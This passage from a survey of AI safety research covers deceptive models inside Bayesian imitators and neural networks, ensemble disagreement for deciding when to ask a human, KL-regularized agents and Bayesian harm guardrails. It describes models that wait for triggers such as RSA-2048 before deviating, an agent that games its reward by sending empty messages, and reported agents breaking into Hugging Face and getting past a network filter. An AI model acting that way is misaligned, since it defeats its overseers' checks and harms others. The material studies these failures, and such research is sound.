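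Deceptive models don't need to take turns if the truth drops out of the top set. Hubinger imagined models that all imitate the truth perfectly until the learner no longer consults it, then deviate together. But perfect imitation can't lower the truth's weight relative to theirs, so this works only if α is too high. Cohen said that the learner never stops consulting the truth if α is low enough, and stops quickly if α is too high.

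Koen Holtman, another commenter, constructed an example with ten billion equally weighted models. Each false model has its own goal and predicts that the demonstrator will smash the machine with a hammer if it misbehaves. The false models therefore imitate the demonstrator until he is distracted, then all predict the same action, which kills him. With α at 10^(-4), the top set can hold only 10,000 models. If ties are broken at random, the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, so the learner almost certainly kills the demonstrator without querying. With α at 10^(-11), the top set includes every model. The true model then disagrees with the others, so the learner queries the demonstrator, and his answer eliminates every false model.

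Holtman also described how, after the killing, the remaining models pursue different goals and disagree, so the learner queries the dead demonstrator and receives no action in reply. These empty replies eventually eliminate every model that would act, so the learner stops and can end up in perfect agreement with the demonstrator it killed.

### The case that imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) took the dispute further, arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept humanity's extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has had the means to take such control, so we can't learn much from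 it about what a person with those means would do. The argument about extinction doesn't depend on that record, since few people with such power would want everyone else dead.

They then reply to six arguments that an imitator could still be dangerous, including Christiano's argument about simulated civilizations. They compare three explanations for a set of recorded human actions.

| Explanation | What it has to describe |
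|---|---|
| Ordinary physics | How the world works, and where in it the data come from |
| Physics, weighted by importance | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world is ours, and where in it the data come from |
| Simulated agents | A universe whose inhabitants sometimes broadcast data from important and exploitable worlds, which such world is ours, and where in it the data come from |

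The agents also have to single out our data from everything else they might predict. Cohen and Hutter conclude that locating the data adds the same complexity in every row, so it gives the agents no advantage. Their remaining advantage is that they concentrate on important worlds, but the second explanation does this too, without simulating anyone. Cohen and Hutter think the second explanation is simpler than the third, because intelligent beings don't automatically engage in such a resource-intensive scheme for such an abstract reward.

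This is a more careful version of Cohen's earlier objection that an honest program could favour important decisions too. Christiano's reply about the length of such a program still applies. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano once responded to the point about location without disputing it, but that his position was unclear from later conversations. Cohen and Hutter still don't estimate how long any of the three explanations is.

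In their reply to Hubinger and colleagues, Cohen and Hutter consider a deceptive agent that forms inside a neural network trained to imitate people. They argue that this agent has no reason to believe the world continues after the next training update, because it exists only because it helps the network predict and has never observed the network affecting anything outside. An agent that also believed its choices would matter later would be more complex and so would have less prior weight.

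They also argue that training would gradually remove the agent. Some part of the network must compute what a human would do, and during training the agent's only task is to approve the result. A component that always approves would do just as well, so training should replace the agent or put its parameters to better use. They don't regard this argument as conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network, particularly on whether the agent and the imitating part share parameters.

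The argument that an idle agent would wear away applies only to training that alters the models. A Bayesian mixture never edits its hypotheses, so an idle agent inside one of them can persist indefinitely, penalized only for the number of bits needed to describe it.

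## From 2017: ensemble disagreement in neural networks

Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, starts with random parameter values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the training data. This produces a single network, whereas the learners in the previous sections get their protection from keeping many hypotheses and detecting when they disagree. Designers who want the same protection for neural networks usually train several networks on the same task, together called an ensemble, and ask a human when the networks disagree.

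### One model instead of a mixture

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compared the search for a neural network to the search for a MAP hypothesis. Hubinger based his main objection to Cohen's approach on the same comparison. Cohen's imitator takes an action only if the true model allows it, whereas gradient descent finds whichever well-performing network is easiest to reach. If that network is deceptive, it helps little that an honest network exists that performs equally well in training.

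Hubinger didn't expect more computing power to change this. He thought that with any given amount of it, a local search, which moves from one network to a slightly better one nearby, would beat a procedure that scores a whole population of models. Cohen doubted that a learner that stops at the easiest model could do science, since scientists come up with many hypotheses and design experiments to choose between them. Hubinger answered that gradient descent only has to find a network that can do science, much as evolution produced intelligent minds without being intelligent. Such a network may compare many theories internally, but it is still one model, and if it is deceptive, there is no other model whose disagreement could reveal the deception.

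Kosoy thought the contrast between Bayesian learning and gradient descent was too sharp. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian updating, meaning it would need only a moderate amount of data to learn whatever is likely under some rich prior. Somebody might then prove a bound for the algorithm and add a confidence threshold that makes it safe. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be roughly Bayesian at some level, but he didn't see why error bounds should follow. Cohen said that neural networks lack such bounds and suggested that gated linear networks, which have them, might be a safer building block.

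Kosoy argued that if gradient descent finds the MAP model, repeating it from different random starting points, or adding noise during training, might produce something like the top set. She also suggested training a second network to make the opposite prediction. If it learns almost as quickly as the first, the data probably don't determine the answer. Very wide networks resemble Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a margin of error with each forecast, and a third option was to take a measure of confidence from one of these.

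Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and that the evidence suggested even less variety among larger networks. He thought it would be very difficult for any local search to produce independent samples from the best models.

### Training on synthetic worlds

Kosoy's most detailed proposal was to train a network to recognize when it should ask. The trainers would generate artificial environments from a prior that favours simplicity, for example by running short programs with a limit on computing time. The network would practise predicting in all of them, which makes this a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Because the trainers built the environments, they know the true probability q of each outcome. The network can query, for a score of 0, or it can give each outcome a probability p and score

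1 − (1 − δ) · max (p + ε)/(q + ε),

where the maximum is over the outcomes, and δ and ε are small numbers that the designer chooses.

With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, a perfect forecast earns 0.1 points. If the network is certain of an outcome that cannot happen, it loses 89.9 points, so it should answer with certainty only if its chance of being completely wrong is below about one in 900. The score depends on the worst overestimate of any outcome's probability, the kind of error that Cohen's imitator also avoids. Kosoy said the formula was probably not quite right but pointed in a promising direction.

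Hubinger objected that training a network on a score doesn't guarantee that it pursues the score, since a deceptive network would do well in training for its own reasons. Kosoy answered that its record would still be evidence. If the network runs in n synthetic worlds without failing, each time for as long as its eventual deployment, its chance of failing in deployment is on the order of 1/n. Three million runs without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails in fewer than one in a million. She conceded that this much testing would take a prohibitive amount of computation, though not an exponential amount.

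This works for a network that deviates at random, but Hubinger was more worried about one that waits for a specific signal. His example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A network could wait to deviate until it sees the two primes, which the testers can't show it because they don't know them. A network that reads the internet could also work out what year it is, or how closely people are watching it.

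Kosoy's network would train only on synthetic worlds, not on the internet. If the real world is in effect another draw from the same prior, nothing would mark the end of training. Hubinger doubted that such a network could compete. He argued that successful designs exploit patterns common in real data, and that later training on real data would swamp whatever the network had learned from the synthetic worlds. Kosoy thought that synthetic data might instead be an advantage. Deep learning needs a lot of data, so one could use it where data are unlimited to find an algorithm that needs much less.

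By the end, Kosoy and Hubinger had narrowed their disagreement. Kosoy argued that if the network can tell deployment from training, the real world isn't a draw from the prior. In that case, she argued, realizability has failed, and the difference between neural networks and Bayesian learners isn't the main problem. Hubinger accepted this under Kosoy's definition of realizability but seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice.

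Even if it holds, the truth's prior weight matters here too. Let f be the network's average failure rate over worlds drawn from the prior, and w the prior weight of the real world. The real world contributes w times its own failure rate to this average, so its failure rate is at most f/w. If w is 2^(-100), three million flawless runs would guarantee nothing about the real world, and the trainers would need roughly 4 × 10^32 to guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent there.

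Kosoy's scheme also assumes that errors in training are harmless. This is reasonable when the worlds are synthetic and sealed, but errors in training and testing are not always harmless. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. In September, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

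### What an ensemble can stand in for

The simplest of Kosoy's suggestions, repeated training, was already common practice. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell published deep ensembles, a method that trains several networks from different random starting points and combines their predictions. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and often diverge elsewhere, and the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

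Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, tried this with networks trained on only eight points from a wavy curve. The spread of ten networks' predictions looked much like the margin of error of a Gaussian process, narrow near the points and wide far from them. This plain version needed 300 passes through the data, while two more elaborate alternatives took 2,400.

Such a spread differs from a Bayesian posterior in several ways that matter for safety. An ensemble has no prior weights, so its designer has nothing to compare with a cutoff like Cohen's α and can't calculate the risk of leaving out the truth. The ensemble may also contain no honest network. If one training run in a hundred produces an honest network and the runs are independent, an ensemble of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would take 459 runs,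 or nearly five million if only one run in 2^20 produces an honest network.

Menda and colleagues note that the compute needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size. This is manageable for ten small networks that control a robot, but ten copies of a large language model require a lot of compute.

A single disagreeing member can make Cohen's imitator query, but many ensemble methods ask for help only when the variance of the members' proposals exceeds a threshold. Suppose nine networks propose a steering angle of 0 and one proposes 1. The variance is 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.1 the system doesn't ask for help. If 99 networks propose 0 and one proposes 1, the variance falls to about 0.01. Adding members makes it more likely that the ensemble includes an honest one, but under this rule it also makes a lone disagreement easier to miss.

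### Robots that hand over control

Roboticists first used a single extra network. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) extended DAgger, an imitation method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. The extension, SafeDAgger, adds a safety network that predicts whether the driving network will steer differently from the expert. When it predicts a difference, the expert takes over.

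They tested it in a racing simulator with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program with full information about the road and the other cars, while the driving network received only camera images. After ordinary training on the expert's driving, the network could not drive reliably alone, but it completed every lap when the safety network could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. After three more rounds of training on the situations the safety network had flagged, the driving network completed the laps without help.

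The safety network isn't an independent check, because its input is the set of features that the driving network's last convolutional layer extracts from the camera image. Zhang and Cho point out that the safety network has separate training data and an easier task, since it may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. But it can't react to anything that the driving network's features leave out.

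Menda and colleagues compared two rules for when a learning network may act. The discrepancy rule, an exact version of what the safety network estimates, lets the learning network act when its proposal is close to the expert's. The doubt rule lets it act when the members of an ensemble agree. They based the doubt rule on the reasoning that experts usually avoid danger, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous, and an ensemble disagrees most in unfamiliar situations.

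Menda and colleagues first tested the two rules on balancing an inverted pendulum, using ten networks. They set both rules to let the learner act in the same fraction of all possible combinations of position and speed. Under the doubt rule, these combinations were close to ones the expert had already labelled. Those allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered, and some were dangerous ones where the networks happened to match the expert.

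A further test used fixed thresholds and trained the learner for six rounds, with 30 repetitions. The doubt rule produced no failures and the learner improved faster, while both versions of the discrepancy rule failed at least occasionally. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running animal with an ensemble of five networks, the doubt rule again gave a better trade-off between how well the learner did alone and how well it did with the expert. The full EnsembleDAgger method requires both conditions, because even in familiar situations the networks can agree on an action far from the expert's.

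A safe expert may have to go near danger, for example to place a glass on a crowded shelf. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combined ensemble disagreement with a second network that estimates the chance of completing the task. The robot asks for help if the situation is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely. The user sets how often the robot may ask, such as on 1 per cent of steps, and the program derives both thresholds from that.

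In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the methods started from 30 human demonstrations. The table compares how the trained robots did alone and with a human available.

| Method | Who or what triggers a request for help | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody | 24 | |
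| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference from the human | 24 | 17 |
| ThriftyDAgger, ensemble only | Disagreement | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Low estimated chance of success | 49 | 12 |
| HG-DAgger | The human, who watches constantly | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Disagreement or low chance of success | 73 | 20 |

The combination clearly beat either part alone when the robot had no help. The results with help are less certain, since 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. ThriftyDAgger used more of the human's time during training, with about 44 human actions per successful episode compared with 20 for SafeDAgger. But it interrupted the human less than once per episode, while SafeDAgger did so nearly four times.

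Interruptions matter if one person supervises several machines. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each look after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the players found 33 pairs, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with the next best method. ThriftyDAgger also worked on a real surgical robot, which routed a cable around four pegs in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

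EnsembleDAgger is still a common baseline. *CubeDAgger* (2025), for example, uses a version of it as a baseline for robots that have to move quickly. In that version, the expert supplies an action at every step so the robot never has to wait. The ensemble determines only whose action the robot carries out, so it doesn't reduce the expert's work.

None of these experiments included a deceptive network. They support the more limited claim that disagreement can reveal unfamiliar situations well enough to prevent accidents, but a deceptive network may deviate in a situation that looks entirely familiar.

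### Ensembles that judge language models

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. This training also favors answers that the reward model overrates. It resembles the problem of deceptive hypotheses more closely than the robot experiments do, because the language model reaches the reward model's errors through optimization rather than by chance.

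Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, to measure how wrong the smaller ones were. They scored each answer either by the lowest score in an ensemble or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. When they used these scores to pick the best of many answers, both methods practically eliminated the harm from excessive optimization and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. With reinforcement learning, ensembles always reduced the harm, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

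In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data can give very different scores once a language model optimizes against them. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) than when they differed only in the final stage. But some bad answers still scored well because every member made the same kind of mistake.

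The two results are compatible. Taking the lowest score helps if at least one judge detects the problem, and Eisenstein and colleagues found problems that none of their judges detected.

### Asking after the mistake

A whole ensemble can miss a problem if the training data never gave any member a reason to learn the relevant distinction. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often jumps over it and keeps going right. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

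Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could fix this. Whenever the agent's confidence fell below a threshold, it asked for an action from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tried five measures of confidence on 1,000 levels, and all five improved the results. However, the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin.

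They then tried a program that detects unusual observations, using either the raw image or the agent's internal features. It did better than the confidence measures, though only barely on raw images. An agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the confidence measures, probably because it brought in the expert early, before the agent had gone past the coin.

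Much better timing was possible, as Trinh and colleagues showed by training two additional programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. A designer normally couldn't train on those levels. The program given the raw image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features don't represent the coin. The agent hadn't needed to detect it in training, since running to the right always worked.

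The coin experiments didn't test ensembles, but ten agents trained on the same levels would probably all learn to run to the right, and would agree with one another as they passed the coin. Disagreement reveals an ambiguity in the data only if different training runs resolve it differently. In Hubinger's example of coloured shapes, networks prefer the rule based on colour, and every member of an ensemble would share that bias.

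A larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The learner trained without access to the expert and then faced changed conditions. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The learners relied on a single network's confidence or on a detector of unusual inputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about ensembles.

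Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the poor results. Each method generated several rules for when to ask an expert, then selected one. Perfect information for the selection helped little in most environments, but replacing the rules with ones trained under the test conditions helped substantially in ten of the 19. This suggests that the selection was mostly good but the available rules were too simple. The experts were programs that always answered, and asking them carried the same penalty each time, so human experts could make the problem harder.

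### How shared errors weaken a committee

Suppose a committee has ten networks, each wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong together on one input in ten billion. Now suppose that on some fraction of inputs all ten give the same answer, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that on the rest they err independently. That fraction equals the correlation between the errors of any two members.

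| Correlation between errors | All 10 members wrong | All 100 members wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^100 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

A correlation of 1 per cent makes a unanimous error ten million times as likely, and adding 90 members doesn't help. Real errors may not follow this pattern, since blind spots can affect some members and not others. But if designers estimate the risk by multiplying the members' error rates, even a weak common cause can make the estimate far too low.

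Language models from different companies can make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

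Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

These studies support what Hubinger told Kosoy about the lack of variety. But they concern ordinary mistakes, and don't show whether deceptive networks would deviate on the same inputs. Two networks could have the same gaps in their knowledge and still pursue different aims, or wait for different signs before deviating.

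Correlation between deceptive hypotheses helps a Bayesian learner that keeps the truth in its top set, because one query can eliminate all those that deviate together. But an ensemble without an honest member is safest when its members deviate at different times, because the others then disagree and the ensemble queries. If they all deviate together, it acts without querying. Before relying on agreement, a designer therefore needs some reason to think that at least one network would disagree, and low error rates on test data can't provide that reason.

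### Text that the model wrote itself

A language model learns to imitate people by predicting the next word of text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own words. This creates the same weakness as in behavioural cloning, because the training score is an average over human-written passages and doesn't limit what the model does after a passage that no person would have written.

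The gap matters more if the model is deceptive, because such a model can predict human text well throughout training and treat its own slips as a sign that training is over. If each word it writes has a one in a thousand chance of being recognizably unlike a person's, a text of a thousand words has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such slip. An honest model that made the same slips would only write somewhat worse text.

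An ensemble trained on the same human text has the same gap. Its members may disagree about how to continue a passage that one of them began, and the designer can then consult a person. But their agreement on human-written text is no evidence that they will disagree when they should.

One remedy, based on DAgger, is to have people continue passages that the model began and to train the model on the results. Longer openings would cover more of the situations that the model creates, but they would also contain more mistakes that a deceptive model could detect, and people would have to write all the continuations. Cohen's imitator gets such data automatically, because its demonstrator answers each query by continuing from whatever the imitator has already done.

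## From 2024: using cautious Bayesian predictors to restrain a stronger agent

Even a perfect imitation of a person can do no better than the person. If another method can produce systems that outperform people, developers will have a strong incentive to use it, however safe imitation is. Cohen and Hutter expected their pessimistic agent to do somewhat better than its mentor. Later work combines the two approaches more directly, with one system pursuing a goal as well as it can and a cautious predictor limiting what it may do.

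### Staying close to a base policy

Developers of language models already do something like this. When they use reinforcement learning to raise a model's reward, they add the penalty mentioned in the previous section for moving away from the original model. They call this KL regularization. If β is the original model, or base policy, and π is the new policy, the penalty depends on

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/β(a)).

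Suppose the new policy always takes a particular action. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.7 nats if the base policy takes that action half the time, 6.9 nats if it does so once in a thousand times, and infinite if it never does. A designer can cap this divergence instead of penalizing it. A cap of 10 nats for a whole episode lets the new policy do with certainty something that the base policy would do in one episode out of 22,026, or do about half the time something that the base policy would do in one episode out of a billion.

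Other measures of distance give less protection. Total variation distance, for example, measures only how much probability moves. Moving one percentage point to a disastrous plan adds the same amount to the distance whether the base policy gave that plan a probability of 5 per cent or zero. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely. So if maximizing the reward is dangerous, dangerous actions become more likely even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

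KL regularization works better if the base policy is trustworthy, but designers have only a learned approximation of the people they trust. An imitator can be accurate by the usual standard and still sometimes take an action its demonstrator never would, as in the earlier example of an action with a 1 per cent chance. A new policy that copies this imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator.

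### What a Bayesian imitator leaves possible

The paper's main theorem is about an imitator that uses a Solomonoff-style mixture over all computable models of the demonstrator. Suppose an event E happens for the first time, such as the agent's first opportunity to send an email to the White House. The imitator has no data on what the demonstrator does in this situation, so it can't rule much out.

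Every model in the mixture has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, the twin predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the agent's goal as effectively as possible. The twin's program is the original's plus a description of E, a description of the goal and a few instructions for finding a good plan. If these additions take 100 bits, each twin has at least 2^(-100) times the weight of its original. Data from before E can't change that ratio, so when E happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^(-100) of the total weight.

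In a forecaster, the twins would be harmless even if they were deceptive hypotheses, because a prior ratio of 2^(-100) gives them almost no influence on the mixture's predictions. But an agent that maximizes reward can look for the twins' plan and adopt it. The mixture gives that plan a probability of at least 2^(-100), so the penalty for following it is at most 100 bits, or 69 nats. This limit covers the agent's whole future, because once the agent starts following the plan, the twins gain weight and the imitator gives the plan's later steps a higher probability.

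Theorem 1 states this in general. Let U be the agent's utility function (its goal), ξ(x) the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and v any number below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve. There is then a policy whose expected utility exceeds v and whose divergence from the imitator, measured in bits from the moment E happens, is less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x)) + d,

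where K is the length of the shortest program for each item and d is a small constant. The third term is there because the search for a plan needs to know when to stop. One can choose v so that the product is a simple number, perhaps at some cost in utility.

The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator is or how far ahead the agent plans. It depends on the amount of training data only indirectly. With more data, some simple events that had never happened will have happened, which makes K(E) larger, but this effect is extremely weak. Reaching step 10^100 for the first time, for example, is an unprecedented event with a very short description. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A patient agent can imitate the base policy until such an event, using none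 of its budget, and then use all of it.

A small enough budget would still prevent the switch, but it might prevent useful work too. Suppose an agent plays 40 moves of chess and each time picks a move that its human demonstrator would choose one time in ten. This uses 92 nats, more than the 69 nats in the example above. A budget large enough for one very good game would therefore also allow a permanent change of policy.

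The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy is close to the imitator. To conclude that the policy is harmful, one must also assume that near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as taking control of the process that assigns the reward. The theorem is also about an ideal predictor that no computer can run. The paper argues that this should not reassure us, because Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and a problem that appears there may also appear as practical systems become more careful.

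### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and his co-authors tested whether a real model shows any of this, using Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The base policy was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

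The agent learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. It used most of its budget in the first few messages. After that, staying silent used little more, because Mixtral by then assigned silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

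A different language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Probably fewer than one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has written "I didn't want to bother you." If that is right, the 10-nat agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them, as the theory predicts.

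Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the total budget did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could therefore miss the problem, because the average falls as the text gets longer, even if the agent makes the same switch at the start.

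The experiment was small, with seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. It supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, while diverging little from the imitator's predictions. It doesn't test whether the best plans for a difficult goal are simple in the relevant sense, since silence is simple whatever reward it earns. In the online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier badly wrong. In both cases, an optimizer finds a point close to normal data where a learned function fails.

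### Regularizing to the pessimistic imitator

Their proposed repair keeps KL regularization but replaces the base policy with ν_α (Definition 4), the 2021 imitator of Cohen and colleagues. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any member of the top set assigns it.

By Theorem 4, if the true model μ is in the top set, any policy whose divergence from ν_α is within a given budget also has a divergence from μ within that budget. This is because ν_α(a) is never greater than μ(a), so replacing μ with ν_α can only increase the divergence. As before, μ stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

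In the earlier example of the delivery robot, the true demonstrator goes straight on 10 per cent of the time, but the ordinary mixture gives this 24 per cent because a false model has most of the weight. Always going straight on has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the mixture and 2.3 nats from either the demonstrator or the pessimistic imitator. An optimizer limited to 1.5 nats could therefore do it if the base policy were the mixture, but not if it were the pessimistic imitator. With the pessimistic imitator, the twins from Theorem 1 are also no longer enough to permit a plan, because every model in the top set, including the true one, must give the plan some probability.

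The drawback is that there may be no useful policy close to ν_α. The robot's three minimum probabilities add up to only 70 per cent, so any policy that always picks an action itself has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, at that junction. Over a hundred similar junctions, the minimum divergence would be about 36 nats, even if the optimizer did no better than the demonstrator. If the models have no action in common, the divergence is infinite. The optimizer must therefore be free to decline to act, and ideally a person takes over when it does. The 2021 bound on queries is encouraging, but nobody has extended it to an agent that may deliberately seek out unfamiliar situations.

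The repair also doesn't fully restrain the optimizer from actions that the demonstrator would take only very rarely. It is at best as safe as regularizing to the demonstrator's true policy, and even then a budget of 10 nats is enough to raise an action's probability from one in a billion to about one half. Only actions that the demonstrator would never take remain impossible at every finite budget.

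Cohen and his co-authors could not test the repair, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. They suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards doing so. But they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models. There was no such argument for the ensembles in the previous section.

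They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible. One commenter objected that it works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if you can extrapolate which outcomes deserve a reward, you can probably also extrapolate normal behaviour. The first commenter thought that you can extrapolate rewards further, since you can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if you would never have thought of the steps to it. This seems right, and it explains why developers want to optimize for outcomes. But it also means that the steps to which an imitator assigns low probability will include both brilliant and dangerous ones.

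### Bounding harm by the most alarming theory

A predictor can instead restrain an agent by estimating how dangerous each proposed action is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm might exceed a threshold. Each of the predictor's hypotheses is now a theory of the world that gives a probability of harm for the action.

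They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. If that person is in the minority, the committee's average forecast of harm may be far too low. The highest forecast can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct one. When the theories have different weights, it is hard to decide how implausible a theory must be before the guardrail can ignore it.

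If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory eventually has more weight than any other. After that, the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm will not underestimate the danger, so the guardrail can use it. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. It also doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the distribution of its data then changes too.

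Propositions 4.3 to 4.5 drop that assumption. By Ville's inequality, the truth's posterior weight stays above δ·w forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The truth's own product of weight and predicted harm is one of those the guardrail considers, so dividing the largest product by δ·w gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm. This is Proposition 4.3:

true probability of harm ≤ max (weight × predicted harm) / (δ·w).

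Proposition 4.4 restates the 2021 guarantee that the truth stays in the top set, here with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ·w. This immediately implies Proposition 4.5, that the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the top set predicts.

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.001 and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, so δ is 0.01. Proposition 4.3 then multiplies the largest product by 100,000, and Proposition 4.5 requires an α below 0.00001. In the table, α is just below this limit and one leading theory has nearly all the weight. In two cases, an alarmist theory gives a probability of 1 that the action will cause harm.

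| Leading theory's probability of harm | Alarmist theory's weight | Average forecast | Limit from 4.3 | Limit from 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.1% | None (above 100%) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.102% | None (above 100%) | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | None | 0.0000001% | 0.01% | 0.0000001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.0000001% |

Proposition 4.3 is useless for an action with a one-in-a-thousand risk, even when the predictor is almost certain of the right theory. Proposition 4.5 is much better in that case, but a single theory with one fifty-thousandth of the weight can block the action. The top set may have room for about 100,000 theories, and the guardrail allows the action only if it is safe under all of them.

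A deceptive theory can't get a dangerous action past this guardrail by predicting that it is safe, as long as the truth is in the top set, because the guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm. But a deceptive theory can block harmless actions by predicting disaster. If the agent then never takes those actions, the theory loses no weight for its wrong predictions. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the predictor has. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate that such actions are safe.

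The records of harm may also be unreliable. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the records show harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data can't separate them. If someone tampers with the records, the data fit the second theory better, and the first loses weight even though it is true. But with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to be in the top set before the first tampering. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then reject an action that would lead to tampering.

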